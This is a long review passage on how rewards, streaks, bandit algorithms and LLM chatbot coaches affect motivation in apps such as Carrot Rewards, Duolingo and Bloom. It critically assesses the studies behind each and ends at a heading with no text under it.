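| "It was fun doing the task" (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 3.45 |
| Syllables recalled, out of 20 | 8.24 | 7.61 |
| Recognition questions correct, out of 40 | 33.03 | 33.29 |

The difference in enjoyment was statistically significant (d = 0.44), but the differences in recall and recognition were not. The extra enjoyment may have come from the breaks rather than the memorising, because people are likely to be in a better mood after a favourite video than after an advertisement. Consistent with this, the two groups didn't differ reliably in how boring or tiring they found the syllables. A group with quiet breaks would have shown whether the videos raised enjoyment or the advertisement lowered it.

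Ozaslan and colleagues suggest that more enjoyable study could keep people working for longer, and that repeatedly pairing work with pleasant breaks might make the work itself less unpleasant, but they tested neither idea. They also did not go on to remove the videos, so nobody knows whether the people who had watched them would then have been more or less willing to memorise another list.

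## Exercise apps that set personal goals and payments

An exercise app can adapt a daily step goal, a message or a payment to each user. Its designers have to decide what the software observes, what it may change and what, if anything, it tries to maximise. *Reduction of Financial Health Incentives and Changes in Physical Activity* (Spilsbury, Wilk and colleagues, 2023) describes the rule behind Carrot Rewards, a Canadian app that ran from 2016 to 2019. The app set each user's daily goal 10% above their median daily steps over the previous 30 days, so a woman with a median of 5,000 steps got a goal of 5,500. Every user earned the same payment, loyalty points worth 4 Canadian cents, for each day they reached their goal.

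A rule like this makes the goal harder to meet for people who improve. If the woman works up to 6,000 steps a day, her goal rises to 6,600. If she slacks off and averages 4,000 for a month, it falls to 4,400, and the same 4 cents become easier to earn.

Other apps predict how each person will respond. Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals*, tested a research app, CalFit, that fits a statistical model to each user's past steps and goals. Once a week, the app chooses the daily goals that the model predicts will produce the most steps in future. The model allows that reaching a goal today may make a person more likely to reach later ones, so an easy goal can be the best choice.

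### How a bandit chooses a message

Some apps choose messages with a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns by trial which option works best for each person and situation. Suppose an app sends a woman one message at 5 pm, either an offer of 20 points for an evening walk or a note about her progress this month. It observes that she has walked less than usual today. Based on similar days, it estimates that she will walk 2,600 steps this evening after an offer and 2,500 after a note. The estimate for the note is less certain because the app has sent fewer notes. Its standard deviation is 300 steps, compared with 200 for the offer.

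The app doesn't simply pick the higher estimate, because then it might never find out that notes work better. In a common method, Thompson sampling, it draws a random number from the bell curve around each estimate and picks the option with the higher draw. Say it draws 2,550 for the offer and 2,700 for the note. It sends the note, and she walks 2,300 steps. A single evening is weak evidence, so the app gives it a fifth of the weight:

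new estimate for the note = (4 × 2,500 + 1 × 2,300) / 5 = 2,460

As the evidence builds up, the draws vary less and the app increasingly picks whichever message produces more steps that evening.

Suppose that each offer of points, unlike a note, also makes her slightly less inclined to walk for her own reasons and lowers her evening total by two steps from then on.

| | Steps after an offer | Steps after a note | Steps with no message |
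|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2,600 | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| After 200 offers | 2,200 | 2,100 | 1,600 |
| After 200 notes | 2,600 | 2,500 | 2,000 |

On any given evening, an offer produces 100 more steps than a note, so a bandit with perfectly accurate estimates would send an offer every time. After 200 evenings of offers, she walks 2,200 steps, compared with 2,500 if the bandit had sent only notes. If she then deletes the app, she walks 1,600 instead of 2,000. The lost motivation lowers her total equally whichever message she gets tonight, so it never affects the bandit's choice. These numbers are invented, but any algorithm scored only on today's steps has the same problem.

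An algorithm that added up steps over a year could avoid this if it could measure the loss. But an app that sends a message every evening has no record of an evening without one, and it usually stops collecting data when the user deletes it.

Researchers often measure results over short periods too. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) reports on eight people whose app suggested activity at set times of day. In the half-hour after those times, they took 125 more steps on average than in a first week without suggestions. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) aims to keep people active for longer. The outcomes it predicts include whether each of 12 participants will view the app's pages, wear a Fitbit and complete a daily check-in. These are signs of engagement with the app, which can continue even if a participant doesn't enjoy the exercise.

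### Trials of personal goals and messages

Zhou and colleagues recruited 64 university staff who wanted to become more active. For a week everyone got the same goals, which rose from 3,000 to 6,000 steps. The app then randomly gave 34 people personal goals and 30 people a fixed goal of 10,000 steps. By the tenth week, daily steps had fallen by 390 in the group with personal goals and by 1,350 in the group with the fixed goal, a difference of 960 steps (95% range 90 to 1,830). Zhou and colleagues think steps fell in both groups because the first week's goals had raised step counts above normal.

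The benefit looks less certain in the weekly averages. The group with personal goals was ahead by 1,078 steps in the tenth week but by only 274 in the ninth, and it was behind in the third and sixth weeks.

By the end of the trial, people with personal goals were meeting them on 34% of days, compared with 19% for people with the fixed goal. The app marked each missed goal with a red bar, so people in the fixed-goal group saw a red bar on about four days in five. In the laboratory experiments, rewards did the most harm when some people got less than the full reward, so an attainable goal may protect a walker's sense of competence. We can't tell from this trial, because Zhou and colleagues didn't measure intrinsic motivation. The groups didn't differ on a questionnaire about barriers to exercise, such as lack of willpower. The researchers removed the app from people's phones at the final session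 and didn't track the participants after that.

Personalised messages have had smaller effects at a larger scale. *NudgeRank* (2024) describes a system that sent 1.12 million health messages in 12 weeks. In one group, people who got messages took 3,088 steps a day, compared with 2,909 for people who didn't. In another group, the figures were 3,900 and 3,827. Recipients opened only 13% of the messages. Those who opened more also walked more, but this may be because keen walkers are more likely to open messages about walking.

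Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) combined a bandit algorithm with a language model in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*. Each day for 28 days, participants reported their state of mind and then received one message about exercise. The message prompted them to review their own activity, described the benefits of exercise, warned of the harms of inactivity or compared them with other people. The researchers randomly chose one of five ways to produce each day's message, and participants rated how acceptable the message was from 1 to 5. Of the 93 people who enrolled, 54 took part actively, and they rated 941 messages in total.

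| Choice of message type | Wording | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Fixed template | 2.62 |
| Bandit | Fixed template | 2.76 |
| Language model | Language model | 3.79 |
| Language model with ten days of history | Language model | 3.89 |
| Bandit | Language model | 3.79 |

People rated the language model's wording about a point higher than the templates, but its messages were also longer, which may have made them seem more personal. The bandit added little, possibly because the formula Song and colleagues give for it predicts a rating by adding the effect of the person's state to the effect of the message type. The effect of the person's state is the same for all four types, so it cancels out when the algorithm compares them. Such a bandit can learn which type gets the best ratings overall, but not which type suits a confident person or an anxious one.

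The bandit's score was the rating, so it learned to send messages that people liked, whether or not they then went for a walk. Song and colleagues measured motivation with a standard questionnaire based on self-determination theory, but they could match answers from the first and last days for only 28 people. On a scale from 0 to 4, these people reported less guilt about not exercising (down 0.68) and agreed more that exercise is a waste of time (up 0.46). Less guilt could be a gain in autonomy, but more agreement that exercise is a waste of time suggests a loss of motivation. Neither change was statistically significant after correction for the number of questions tested.

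These changes can't show how any one method affected motivation, because every participant received a random mixture of all five. Participants also answered the final questionnaire during exams, when several felt they had no time for exercise.

He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, tested a different kind of personalisation. Their software put a participant's face on a video of a fitter person doing the same exercise. In a one-week study with 28 people, some watched these videos, some heard encouragement in a clone of their own voice, and a control group got neither. Every day, all participants did crunches and wall-sits (holding a sitting position against a wall) until they were exhausted.

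By the end of the week, the video group's crunches had improved by about 62 percentage points more than the control group's, but their wall-sits showed no reliable advantage. The cloned voice had no reliable benefit, and many participants found it funny or distracting. In a four-week study of the videos with 31 people, the video group kept its higher performance, but the two groups' rates of improvement began to converge after two weeks. In interviews, participants said they got used to the videos but kept the goal they had taken from them.

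He and colleagues call this internalisation. That would be good for autonomy, but only 15 of the 31 people were still taking part at the end. Participants also earned $20 for each full week they completed, which gave them another reason to continue. The video group kept watching throughout the study, so its results show that the novelty wore off but not what people do when the videos stop.

### Carrot Rewards after the payment cut

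In December 2018, Carrot Rewards stopped its daily payments in Ontario because it was short of money, but continued them in British Columbia and in Newfoundland and Labrador. Spilsbury and colleagues used this as a natural experiment. For 338,025 users with complete data, they compared daily steps just before the cut and about two months later.

| Province | Daily payments | Steps before | Steps after | Change |
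|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | Stopped | 6,153 | 5,786 | −367 |
| British Columbia | Continued | 6,535 | 6,366 | −169 |
| Newfoundland and Labrador | Continued | 5,574 | 5,481 | −93 |

Canadians walk less in winter, so steps fell everywhere, but daily steps fell by 198 more in Ontario than in British Columbia, and by 274 more than in Newfoundland and Labrador. An earlier study had found that users walked about 900 more steps a day after a year with the app, so Ontario users seem to have kept most of that gain after the cut.

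Users could still earn 40 cents a week after the cut if they and a partner reached ten daily goals between them, so payments were not fully removed. Spilsbury and colleagues calculate that the cut removed 90% of what users had been earning, but someone with a keen partner could still earn more than the 28 cents that a week of daily payments had been worth. Users in the other two provinces were still receiving daily payments, so the study had no unpaid comparison group to test for crowding out.

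Spilsbury and colleagues emphasise that steps didn't fall among inactive users, who walked fewer than 5,000 steps a day. In Ontario these users gained 107 steps after the cut, but similar users gained 234 in British Columbia and 187 in Newfoundland and Labrador. Losing the payments may therefore have slightly reduced the Ontario users' gain.

Nguyen, Faulkner and colleagues (2025), in *Can fitness apps work long term?*, followed 516,818 Ontario users for up to two years. People who joined in spring 2017 received daily payments for their whole first year, and after 12 months they were walking 595 more steps a day than at the start. People who joined in spring 2018 lost the payments partway through the year, and after 12 months they were walking only 80 more steps a day than at the start, so on average they had not fallen below their starting level. The data cover only people who kept the app,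 and early joiners may have been more determined to change.

The results look very different when Nguyen and colleagues divide users by how much they walked at the start.

| Daily steps at the start | Change after 12 months | Change after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5,000 | +1,968 | +1,986 |
| 5,000 to 7,499 | +334 | +85 |
| 7,500 to 9,999 | −828 | −1,318 |
| 10,000 or more | −3,077 | −3,969 |

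Nguyen and colleagues consider crowding out as an explanation for why the most active walkers later walked less, but regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. The app measured each person's starting level over only one or two weeks. Some people who walked 10,000 steps a day in that period were more active than usual, and their average would have fallen later even without the app. Similarly, the average would have risen for people who were less active than usual when they started.

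Nguyen and colleagues argue that regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the results, partly because they adjusted for age, season and other factors. But these adjustments can't remove the effect of chance on how active a person was in their first fortnight. The larger falls after two years are harder to explain by one unusual fortnight, but people's habits also change over time, and far fewer users remained by then. Very active users may also have lost interest because the app gave them goals of up to 15,000 steps.

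The payment cut can't explain falls of several thousand steps. Among Ontario users who had been walking at least 5,000 steps a day, Spilsbury and colleagues found a fall of only 232 steps after the cut. Crowding out could still have begun while the payments continued. The best test would be to follow equally active people who didn't use the app, because regression to the mean would affect both groups alike. Nguyen and colleagues had no such group, and no data on whether anyone came to enjoy walking less.

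Carrot Rewards closed on 19 June 2019, when its government funding fell short. The step data end the day before, so there is no record of what its users did after all the rewards stopped.

Smaller trials of payments for exercise have followed people for longer after the payments ended, and they don't point to crowding out on average. Salmani, Prapavessis and colleagues (2025), in *Financial incentives for physical activity in adults*, found 29 recent trials. Eight of these kept measuring after payments ended, for about seven weeks on average. In the trials whose step counts could be pooled, people who had been paid still walked slightly more than the control groups (d = 0.20, range 0.01 to 0.40). In a trial listed in Evidation's *Publications & Abstracts*, people who had received constant payments walked about 330 more steps a day than the control group one week after the payments ended,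 but there was no significant difference after two or three weeks.

### What surveys of users can show

Researchers have also looked for crowding out by asking people about their motives. Huang, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *Motivation crowding effects on the intention for continued use*, studied three of the most popular fitness apps in China: Keep, Huawei's health app and Xiaomi's sports app. They interviewed 30 users about why they used the apps, then surveyed 514. Most interviewees talked about improving themselves or keeping up a routine, and only five mentioned money or prizes.

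In the survey, people who said that coupons and prize draws inspired them tended to score higher on intrinsic motivation. Huang and colleagues conclude that financial rewards "crowd in", or increase, intrinsic motivation. But they surveyed everyone only once, so they can't tell which came first. The rewards may have increased people's interest, or people who already liked the app may have been more likely to like its coupons. Some people also tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, which could produce the same pattern.

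The study's measure of intrinsic motivation is broad, with statements such as "I become less lazy with this app" and "Using the app is fun". A person could agree with both and still dislike exercise. Liking the rewards had almost no correlation with finding the app fun (0.07), the part of the measure closest to enjoyment, and only weak correlations with self-control (0.15) and self-development (0.18).

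The survey's main outcome was whether people intended to keep using the app. Intentions can show what current users value and which features might keep them. But the survey leaves out people who have already quit, and it can't show whether those who stay would exercise without the rewards. Someone whose interest now depends on points would also strongly intend to keep the app.

*Predicting Outcomes from Engagement With Specific Components* comes a little closer to testing for crowding out, because it compares people's motivation with their use of rewards in an actual incentive scheme. People who redeemed more of their rewards did not differ from others in intrinsic motivation. The paper presents this as evidence against crowding out, but everyone in the comparison could earn rewards, and someone who rarely redeems her points may still be walking to earn them.

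### Rewarding the wrong measure

A reward can also do harm by keeping people motivated to do something that is bad for them. *Nutrition apps can help build healthy habits* (June 2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes this risk in calorie-counting apps, which give badges and streaks for logging meals or meeting targets. Courtney Simpson, a psychologist who directs an eating disorders programme in Seattle, says some of these apps encourage calorie goals that are far too low for any adult. The game features then keep people coming back to a goal they can't meet, and the shame may contribute to binge eating.

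Isabella Anderberg, a psychologist at Flinders University in Australia who studies digital dieting, says calorie tracking can reinforce behaviours linked to disordered eating. She says people who already believe thinner is better are more likely to misuse the apps. Health professionals she interviewed also saw benefits, especially in planning meals for people with diabetes or heart disease. The report doesn't estimate how many users are harmed. People with eating problems may also seek out calorie counters, so a higher rate of these problems among users would not prove that the apps caused them.

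The harm Simpson describes differs from crowding out. Suppose an app gives a woman a badge for every day she stays under 1,200 calories, and she does so for three months. She looks highly motivated in the app's records, but she has learned to ignore her hunger. Anderberg worries about this loss of attention to the body's signals. An algorithm that personalised the badges to extend her streak would make the problem worse. Removing the badges might help, but setting a safer target would matter more.

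Even a harmless target can create pressure. One user told the Associated Press that a badge for her logging streak gave her a small boost, while a reminder that she hadn't entered her lunch felt like a scolding. In Deci's terms, the badge was informational and the reminder was controlling.

Commercial coaching apps mostly reward what they can count. Keep, Huawei's app and Xiaomi's app give badges, levels and points for completing set activities, and users can exchange the points for coupons or cash. Nutrition apps such as MyFitnessPal and Noom use game features to keep people logging. Neither the makers of these apps nor the companies selling newer coaches built on language models appear to have published data on motivation, though they may hold some privately.

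Companies could fairly cheaply collect data on whether people keep exercising after they leave an app. Carrot Rewards read its step counts from the phone's health records, and a phone keeps counting steps after its owner stops using a coaching app. A company could give some users a version without rewards, then ask everyone who leaves to share their step counts for another three months and answer a few questions about whether they still enjoy exercise.

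## Duolingo's streaks, leagues and machine-chosen reminders

A phone can keep counting steps after its owner deletes an exercise app, but nothing on it measures how much Spanish she remembers after she deletes a language app. Language apps tend to reward what is easy to count, such as days, lessons and correct answers. The largest of them, Duolingo, had 64.9 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026). Duolingo uses nearly every type of reward that psychologists have tested in the laboratory.

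### What earns a reward

A user must finish at least one lesson a day to extend her streak. A missed day resets it to zero unless she has a streak freeze, an item that covers the gap. She also earns experience points (XP) for lessons. In *I love Duolingo, but its XP Boosts are driving me mad*, Siddiqui (2026) describes a treasure chest that opens after a lesson and triples his points for the next ten minutes. He can't save the boost for later.

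Points decide a user's place in a weekly league. Hadi Mogavi, Haq and colleagues (2022) explain in *When Gamification Spoils Your Learning* that the app placed users at random in groups of 30, so a beginner in Japanese might compete with someone revising French grammar. High scorers moved up a league and low scorers moved down.

Duolingo also limits how much people can study without paying. Under the old system, free users lost a heart for each mistake, and beginners were twice as likely as others to run out in the middle of a lesson. In 2025 Duolingo began replacing hearts with Energy, a battery that drains a little with every lesson. Users can restore some of it by getting several answers right in a row, watching an advert or spending gems, the app's currency. Otherwise it takes about a day to recharge.

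Duolingo's main AI feature is Video Call, a spoken conversation with an animated character called Lily. Sanders (2026) reports in *What Duolingo (DUOL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* that the cost of a call has fallen from about 30 cents to well under one cent. Duolingo is therefore ending its most expensive subscription, Max, and moving Video Call to the cheaper Super tier, where about ten times as many people can use it.

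The table applies cognitive evaluation theory, the account of controlling and informational rewards, to each feature.

| Feature | What it depends on | Predicted effect on interest |
|---|---|---|
| Streak | Taking part every day | May reduce autonomy, especially if reminders threaten a loss |
| Experience points | Finishing lessons | May reduce autonomy, and give little news about ability |
| Timed boost | Finishing lessons before the clock runs out | Adds the pressure of a deadline |
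| League | Beating other people | May reduce autonomy in winners, and competence too in losers |
| Energy bonus | Several right answers in a row | Good news about ability, but tied to permission to continue |
| Video Call | Having a subscription | Little harm, unless Lily's comments feel controlling |

The change from hearts to Energy shows how hard it is to apply these predictions to a real product. Losing a heart signalled failure to a beginner. Energy removes that penalty, but it also runs down for people who make no mistakes. Statementdog's *Duolingo Inc (DUOL) 2025 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2025), a record of an earnings call, notes that Energy raised daily users, revenue and time spent in the app, but that some very active free users objected. Those users probably include many who enjoy studying, and if they leave, a rise in the average can hide the loss.

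### Why a streak resembles guilt

Missing a day barely sets back a learner who is interested in Spanish, but it ends a 300-day streak. A learner who wants to protect the streak can do the shortest, easiest lesson available at ten to midnight, even if it teaches her nothing. In self-determination theory, this kind of motivation, driven by guilt or pride, is called introjected regulation.

*I'm finally quitting Duolingo after the latest controversial change* (Android Authority, 2025) is a user's account of leaving the app after more than 700 days. She had thought about abandoning her streak some months earlier, but kept it going because the mascot pestered her and the number felt like an achievement. She left when Duolingo's Energy system limited how much she could learn for free. In Duolingo's records, those last months would look the same as months when she was enthusiastic.

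In *On or Off Track* (2022), Silverman and Barasch tested streaks in seven studies, with more than 4,000 participants in total according to INSEAD Knowledge. People were more likely to repeat an activity when a log highlighted an unbroken streak than when it highlighted a broken one. The difference depended on how the log represented their past behaviour rather than on what they had done. Silverman and Barasch conclude that maintaining a recorded streak becomes a goal in itself.

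Interest in the activity can't easily explain this result, since displaying the same history differently doesn't make French more or less interesting. The gap was also wider when people blamed themselves for the break than when they blamed something outside their control, as one would expect from guilt. But someone who missed a day because the app crashed may instead feel that her streak still counts, and so have less reason to give up. The main comparison was between intact and broken streaks, so it doesn't show whether people with streaks end up doing more than people who never had one.

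The gap shrank when people could repair a broken streak. In June 2026, Duolingo let users restore their longest streak by completing three lessons. Duolingo's *Shareholder letter Q2 2026* (2026) reports that 15.4 million people did so, including nearly 8 million who had no active streak at the time. The other 7 million or so already had a streak and did the lessons to get a bigger number. People wanted the restored figure even though it no longer described an unbroken run of days, much as Silverman and Barasch would predict.

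Luis von Ahn, Duolingo's chief executive, told investors that these users were staying longer than people who return to the app usually do, according to AllMind AI's *Q2 2026 Duolingo Inc Earnings Call* (2026). This is weak evidence that the restored streaks caused them to stay. They had chosen to take part and had finished three lessons, so they were probably already more motivated than the average returning user.

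### How the reminder algorithm works

Duolingo sends most users a daily reminder to practise. It used to pick each one at random from a pool of prewritten messages. In 2020, two of its researchers, Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles, published a bandit algorithm to make the choice. Duolingo explains on its blog that the algorithm's "payout" is a completed lesson. The designers had to solve two problems that an ordinary bandit algorithm would handle badly.

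Some messages go only to certain people. A warning about a long streak can go only to users who have one, and many of them would do a lesson whatever the message said. The algorithm therefore compares each message with other messages sent to the same type of user. Invented figures show the difference this makes:

| Message | Finished a lesson after this message | Finished a lesson after other messages, same type of user | Relative gain |
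|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about a long streak | 42% | 40% | 5% |
| Plain invitation to practise | 12% | 10% | 20% |

The streak warning has the higher success rate, but the plain invitation makes more difference to the people who get it.

Messages also become less effective with repetition, but a standard bandit algorithm keeps using the best option it finds. Duolingo's version lowers the score of any message the user has seen recently, and the penalty fades along the same kind of curve the company uses to model how people forget words. Suppose the penalty starts at 16 points and halves every ten days. Just after a user gets the plain invitation, its score falls from 20 to 4, so the streak warning, with a score of 5, becomes the better choice. Ten days later, the invitation's score is back up to 12, and it is the better choice again.

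Duolingo Research has released the training data, which covers about 200 million reminders and records whether each user responded within two hours. In the live experiment, the engineers tracked how many lessons users completed and how many users opened the app again after a given number of days, according to Normcore Tech, a technology newsletter. Yancey and Settles reported 0.5% more daily users than under the previous system, and 2% better retention of new users. These measures of lessons and return visits don't show whether anyone learned more.

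The algorithm also compares messages only with one another, not with sending nothing, so like the bandit in the walking example it would miss a gradual loss of motivation. A completed lesson also doesn't show why the user did it. Duolingo jokes on its blog that most readers have probably felt a bit guilty when swiping a reminder away, and the writer behind Normcore Tech says that one message she often gets makes her feel "super guilty every time". Though no one designed it to, the algorithm will favour messages that cause guilt if they lead to more lessons within two hours than messages that arouse curiosity.

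No successor to this algorithm appears to have been published, though Duolingo may well use one. The messages have also changed. Deconstructor of Fun, a games-industry publication, describes reminders written in the voices of recurring characters, as well as notifications from real friends. In one example, Lily, who is also the character on Video Call, says, "It would be a bummer to lose that 36 day streak." A user who has chatted with Lily for weeks may find the message friendlier than an anonymous alert, or harder to ignore. The theory would predict that these two reactions have opposite effects on the user's interest.

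### What Duolingo's experiments optimise

The reminder algorithm is part of a much larger testing programme. Duolingo runs hundreds of experiments a week, giving different users different versions of the app and keeping the changes that do best. In its letter to shareholders, Duolingo says the experiments are mainly meant to improve retention, learning and revenue. It measures retention chiefly by the share of recently active users who come back the next day, which has reached 84%.

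Small changes in this figure matter a great deal to the company. If every user had the same chance p of returning each day, the average unbroken run of days would be 1 / (1 − p). Raising p from 0.83 to 0.84 would lengthen the average run from 5.9 days to 6.25, or about 6%, so a designer who finds a slightly more effective streak warning can show a substantial result.

Von Ahn says the tests have mainly improved retention. Duolingo also set aside $11.4 million in the third quarter for a staff bonus that depends on growth in daily users. That doesn't prove that the company neglects learning, and it has a commercial reason not to exhaust people's patience. Duolingo estimates in its *Form 8-K/A* (2026) that it will give up more than $50 million in 2026 by showing free users fewer adverts and subscription offers, which it thinks had slowed its growth. People who lose interest eventually leave,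 so a company that tracks return visits over years should notice some kinds of harm, but it is less likely to notice when users keep returning because they feel guilty.

Complaints led to another concession in November. Steele (2026) reports in *Duolingo will let you opt out of event screens* that Duolingo planned to let users skip some of the reward screens that follow each lesson, with a small test that month and a wider release in December. One learner had cut back to once a week because of all the tapping. She wrote that she didn't want gems or costumes, only "to understand my husband's abuela". The option covers only certain screens, so she would still have a streak and a league.

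### Earning points without learning

Hadi Mogavi and colleagues studied what happens when users care more about the game than the language. They searched Duolingo's forums with 29 keywords, including "cheat", "streak" and "harmful", and analysed 357 posts and about 30,600 comments from 2012 to 2021. They also interviewed 15 adults who had misused the game features, recruited through advertisements on the forums and social media. The interviewees had used the app for between three weeks and 14 months. Only four were learning mainly for recreation, while the rest had reasons such as work, study or migration.

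Some people kept replaying the same easy stories or the first lesson for points, which users call farming. Others cheated. One interviewee paid for a hacking tool in protest at a change to the points system. A forum user described doing countless lessons without taking notes or trying to remember anything.

The points system made repeating easy material a sensible way to compete. Suppose a learner gets ten minutes of triple points. A story she already knows takes two minutes, a new grammar lesson takes five, and each normally earns 20 points. She could earn 300 points by rereading familiar stories, but only 120 by taking new grammar lessons.

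| How she spends ten minutes | Normal points | Triple points |
|---|---|---|
| Five familiar stories | 100 | 300 |
| Two new grammar lessons | 40 | 120 |

She normally gives up 60 points by choosing grammar, and 180 during the boost. These numbers are invented, but Siddiqui says he rushes through lessons during a boost to climb the league table. The points computed for to-do lists in Lieder's experiments were meant to prevent this by rewarding progress towards a goal instead of activity.

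Leagues add to the problem because no amount of study is enough. One forum user dropped out of the top league after earning 800 points in a week, although the app described 50 points a day, or 350 a week, as an extreme goal. An interviewee who suspected that everyone else in the league was cheating decided to cheat too.

Interviewees said that misuse had damaged their learning. One cheated his way up the leaderboard, then found that he got most answers wrong without cheating and lost confidence that he could learn Chinese at all. Another felt too guilty to study for weeks. A third lost the drive to learn languages after many nights of farming, and came to see real learning as an obstacle to success in the game. This resembles value capture, in which a simple score replaces a person's own richer values. One forum user wrote that his brother had abandoned his account after losing a 110-day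 streak.

Of the evidence on Duolingo, the third interviewee's story comes closest to showing crowding out. But the researchers recruited people because they had misused the app, and designed their forum search to find complaints, so neither source can show how common such experiences are. People may also have started farming points because they were already bored with the language, in which case the points didn't cause the boredom. The forum posts end in July 2021, so Duolingo may have closed some of the loopholes since.

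### Evidence that gamification helps

Experiments in schools have had more favourable results. *A Meta-Analysis of Gamification's Impact on Student Motivation in K-12 Education* (2025) combines 41 results from 31 studies of pupils from primary to high school. Its effect size, g, is a version of d corrected for small samples.

| Outcome or group | Effect (g) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All motivation | 0.65 | 0.44 to 0.87 |
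| Intrinsic motivation | 0.64 | 0.24 to 1.04 |
| Extrinsic motivation | 0.71 | 0.15 to 1.28 |
| Primary pupils | 0.31 | 0.03 to 0.58 |
| Secondary pupils | 1.02 | 0.64 to 1.39 |
| High school pupils | 0.82 | 0.52 to 1.12 |

The effect on intrinsic motivation is clearly positive, which is evidence against the idea that points and badges routinely destroy interest as soon as pupils meet them. The paper also concludes that gamification raises extrinsic motivation more than intrinsic motivation, but the figures don't support that. The gap is only 0.075, with a 95% range of about −0.61 to +0.76 if the two estimates are independent. The difference between primary and secondary pupils is more convincing. Younger children benefited least, and in Deci's meta-analysis, rewards for taking part also reduced their interest most.

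The studies' results vary widely, and about 89% of that variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular app. A classroom quiz with a story and teams might differ from a streak as much as praise differs from a cash prize.

Most importantly, the meta-analysis gives no separate result for motivation after the game elements were removed. Researchers in this field usually give questionnaires at the end of a gamified course, when pupils have just been playing. A pupil who says then that she enjoys maths may be enjoying the game, so even a large positive effect at that point is compatible with crowding out once the game elements are gone.

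Jiang, Rollinson and colleagues, most of them Duolingo employees, reported in 2021 that people who had finished the app's beginner material in Spanish or French read and listened about as well as university students who had taken four semesters of the language. This is good evidence that determined users can learn from the app. But the study covered only people who finished, and all of them had the streaks and points, so it can't show whether those features helped or whether the learners kept up the language afterwards.

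Von Ahn says that users who came to Duolingo through promotions with two video games stayed after the promotional rewards ended. He thinks this is because the rewards required them to come back over several days, which helped them form a habit. But there was apparently no comparison group, and these users still had Duolingo's streaks, points and leagues.

In a similar promotion, now running until 29 December, the mobile game Pokémon GO (2026) offers players a new reward for each day they do at least one Duolingo lesson. If Duolingo had withheld the offer from a random group of users, it could compare how many lessons the two groups do in January, after the rewards end. To test whether its permanent features crowd out motivation, Duolingo would need to take streaks, points and reminders away from users who have them, and compare those users with others who had never had them.

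## Bloom, a chatbot coach tested against the same app without it

Bloom is an iPhone app for people who want to exercise more. Its chatbot, a cartoon bee called Beebo, runs on the language model GPT-4o. Researchers at Stanford University (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2026) gave 26 people the full app for four weeks and 28 people the same app without Beebo or any other text generated by the model.

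Duolingo and Carrot Rewards mostly use rewards to try to change what people do, whereas Beebo is supposed to help people find their own reasons to exercise. In self-determination theory, this would be internalisation, which should make people better able to keep exercising without the coach.

### Motivational interviewing by prompts

Beebo uses motivational interviewing, a style of counselling in which the counsellor draws out a person's own reasons for changing and asks permission before giving advice. If a woman says she would like to be fitter but is too tired after work, the counsellor might ask what being fitter would let her do, rather than telling her to exercise before breakfast. If she says she wants to keep up with her grandchildren, the counsellor rephrases this so that she hears her own reason, then asks whether she would like a suggestion.

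Language models don't do this well by default. In *GPTCoach*, Jörke, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier version of the coach that could hold only a first conversation. When they simply told GPT-4 to run that conversation, it went off topic and gave unsolicited advice, so they split the work between several prompts, as Bloom also does.

One prompt gives the model its current topic, such as past experience, obstacles or goals. After each message from the user, another prompt has the model check whether it has covered that topic, and the conversation moves on only if it has. The model is then prompted to pick one of 11 counselling strategies, such as asking a question, reflecting back what the user said, or reframing, and finally to write a reply that follows it. If a woman complains that her husband nags her about the gym, a reframing reply might suggest that he is worried about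 her health.

To test the effect of the extra prompts, the GPTCoach team generated 160 conversations in which a user mentions an obstacle to exercise. A trained coder classified the next reply from each system without knowing which one had produced it.

| Replies that contained | GPT-4 without the extra prompts | GPTCoach |
|---|---|---|
| A question | 20.0% | 98.1% |
| Advice without permission | 43.1% | 8.1% |
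| Advice with permission | 35.0% | 0.6% |

The prompts may have gone too far by replacing nearly all the advice with questions, including advice that motivational interviewing allows. Sixteen people tried GPTCoach for an hour each. Most felt supported, but one found the questions "a little overwhelming" and several wanted more specific advice.

Professional coders also judged these 16 conversations, and rated 62% of the chatbot's behaviours as consistent with motivational interviewing, 31% as neutral and 7% as inconsistent. But only 0.3% emphasised the person's autonomy, and only 2.1% were complex reflections, which go beyond repeating what the person said. A coach can therefore avoid pressuring people and still do little to help them work out why they want to change. An experienced coder compared GPTCoach to a counsellor in training.

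Bloom's safety filter checks each of Beebo's messages for five kinds of harm and rewrites those that fail. One kind is encouraging a user who is motivated by guilt or low self-worth. Beebo is supposed to offer a more positive reason instead.

### Plans and a garden

After the first conversation, Beebo proposes a plan for the week, such as a 20-minute walk at 8 am on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. The user can accept it or ask for changes. Bloom doesn't impose a daily step goal, unlike apps that set one by algorithm. At a weekly check-in, Beebo reviews how the plan went. If the user completed it and still exercises less than health guidelines recommend, Beebo praises them and discusses adding a little more. If they didn't complete it, Beebo asks about obstacles and suggests something easier. Between check-ins, the user can tell Beebo that it is raining and ask to swap a bike ride for something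 indoors.

People in the group without Beebo chose their activities from a menu. They answered the same questions about their goals in writing, but the app didn't use their answers. They received template-based reminders on the same schedule.

Both groups had a garden on their phone's lock screen. A flower grows each time a person completes another fifth of the week's plan, and it blooms when she completes the whole plan. Finished flowers stay, but an unfinished flower starts over the next week, even if she completed four-fifths of the plan. Each workout also adds a bee or a butterfly, and longer workouts add larger ones.

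In Deci's terms, the garden is an expected reward for finishing, though a drawing of a flower may not count as tangible. Because both groups had the garden, the study can't show whether it affected anyone's interest in exercise.

The garden grows with the share of the plan a person completes, so planning less can also make it grow. Suppose a woman plans five sessions and completes three, which is 60%. If she asks Beebo to delete the other two, and deleted sessions no longer count, she has completed 100%. People with Beebo edited their plans 6.9 times a week and completed 87% of what they had planned, compared with 5.6 times and 83% in the other group. Easier plans could explain some of the difference in completion. One participant complained that Beebo was "talking me out of doing the work", while another said that moving a session let her exercise when she would otherwise have missed it.

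### Activity after four weeks

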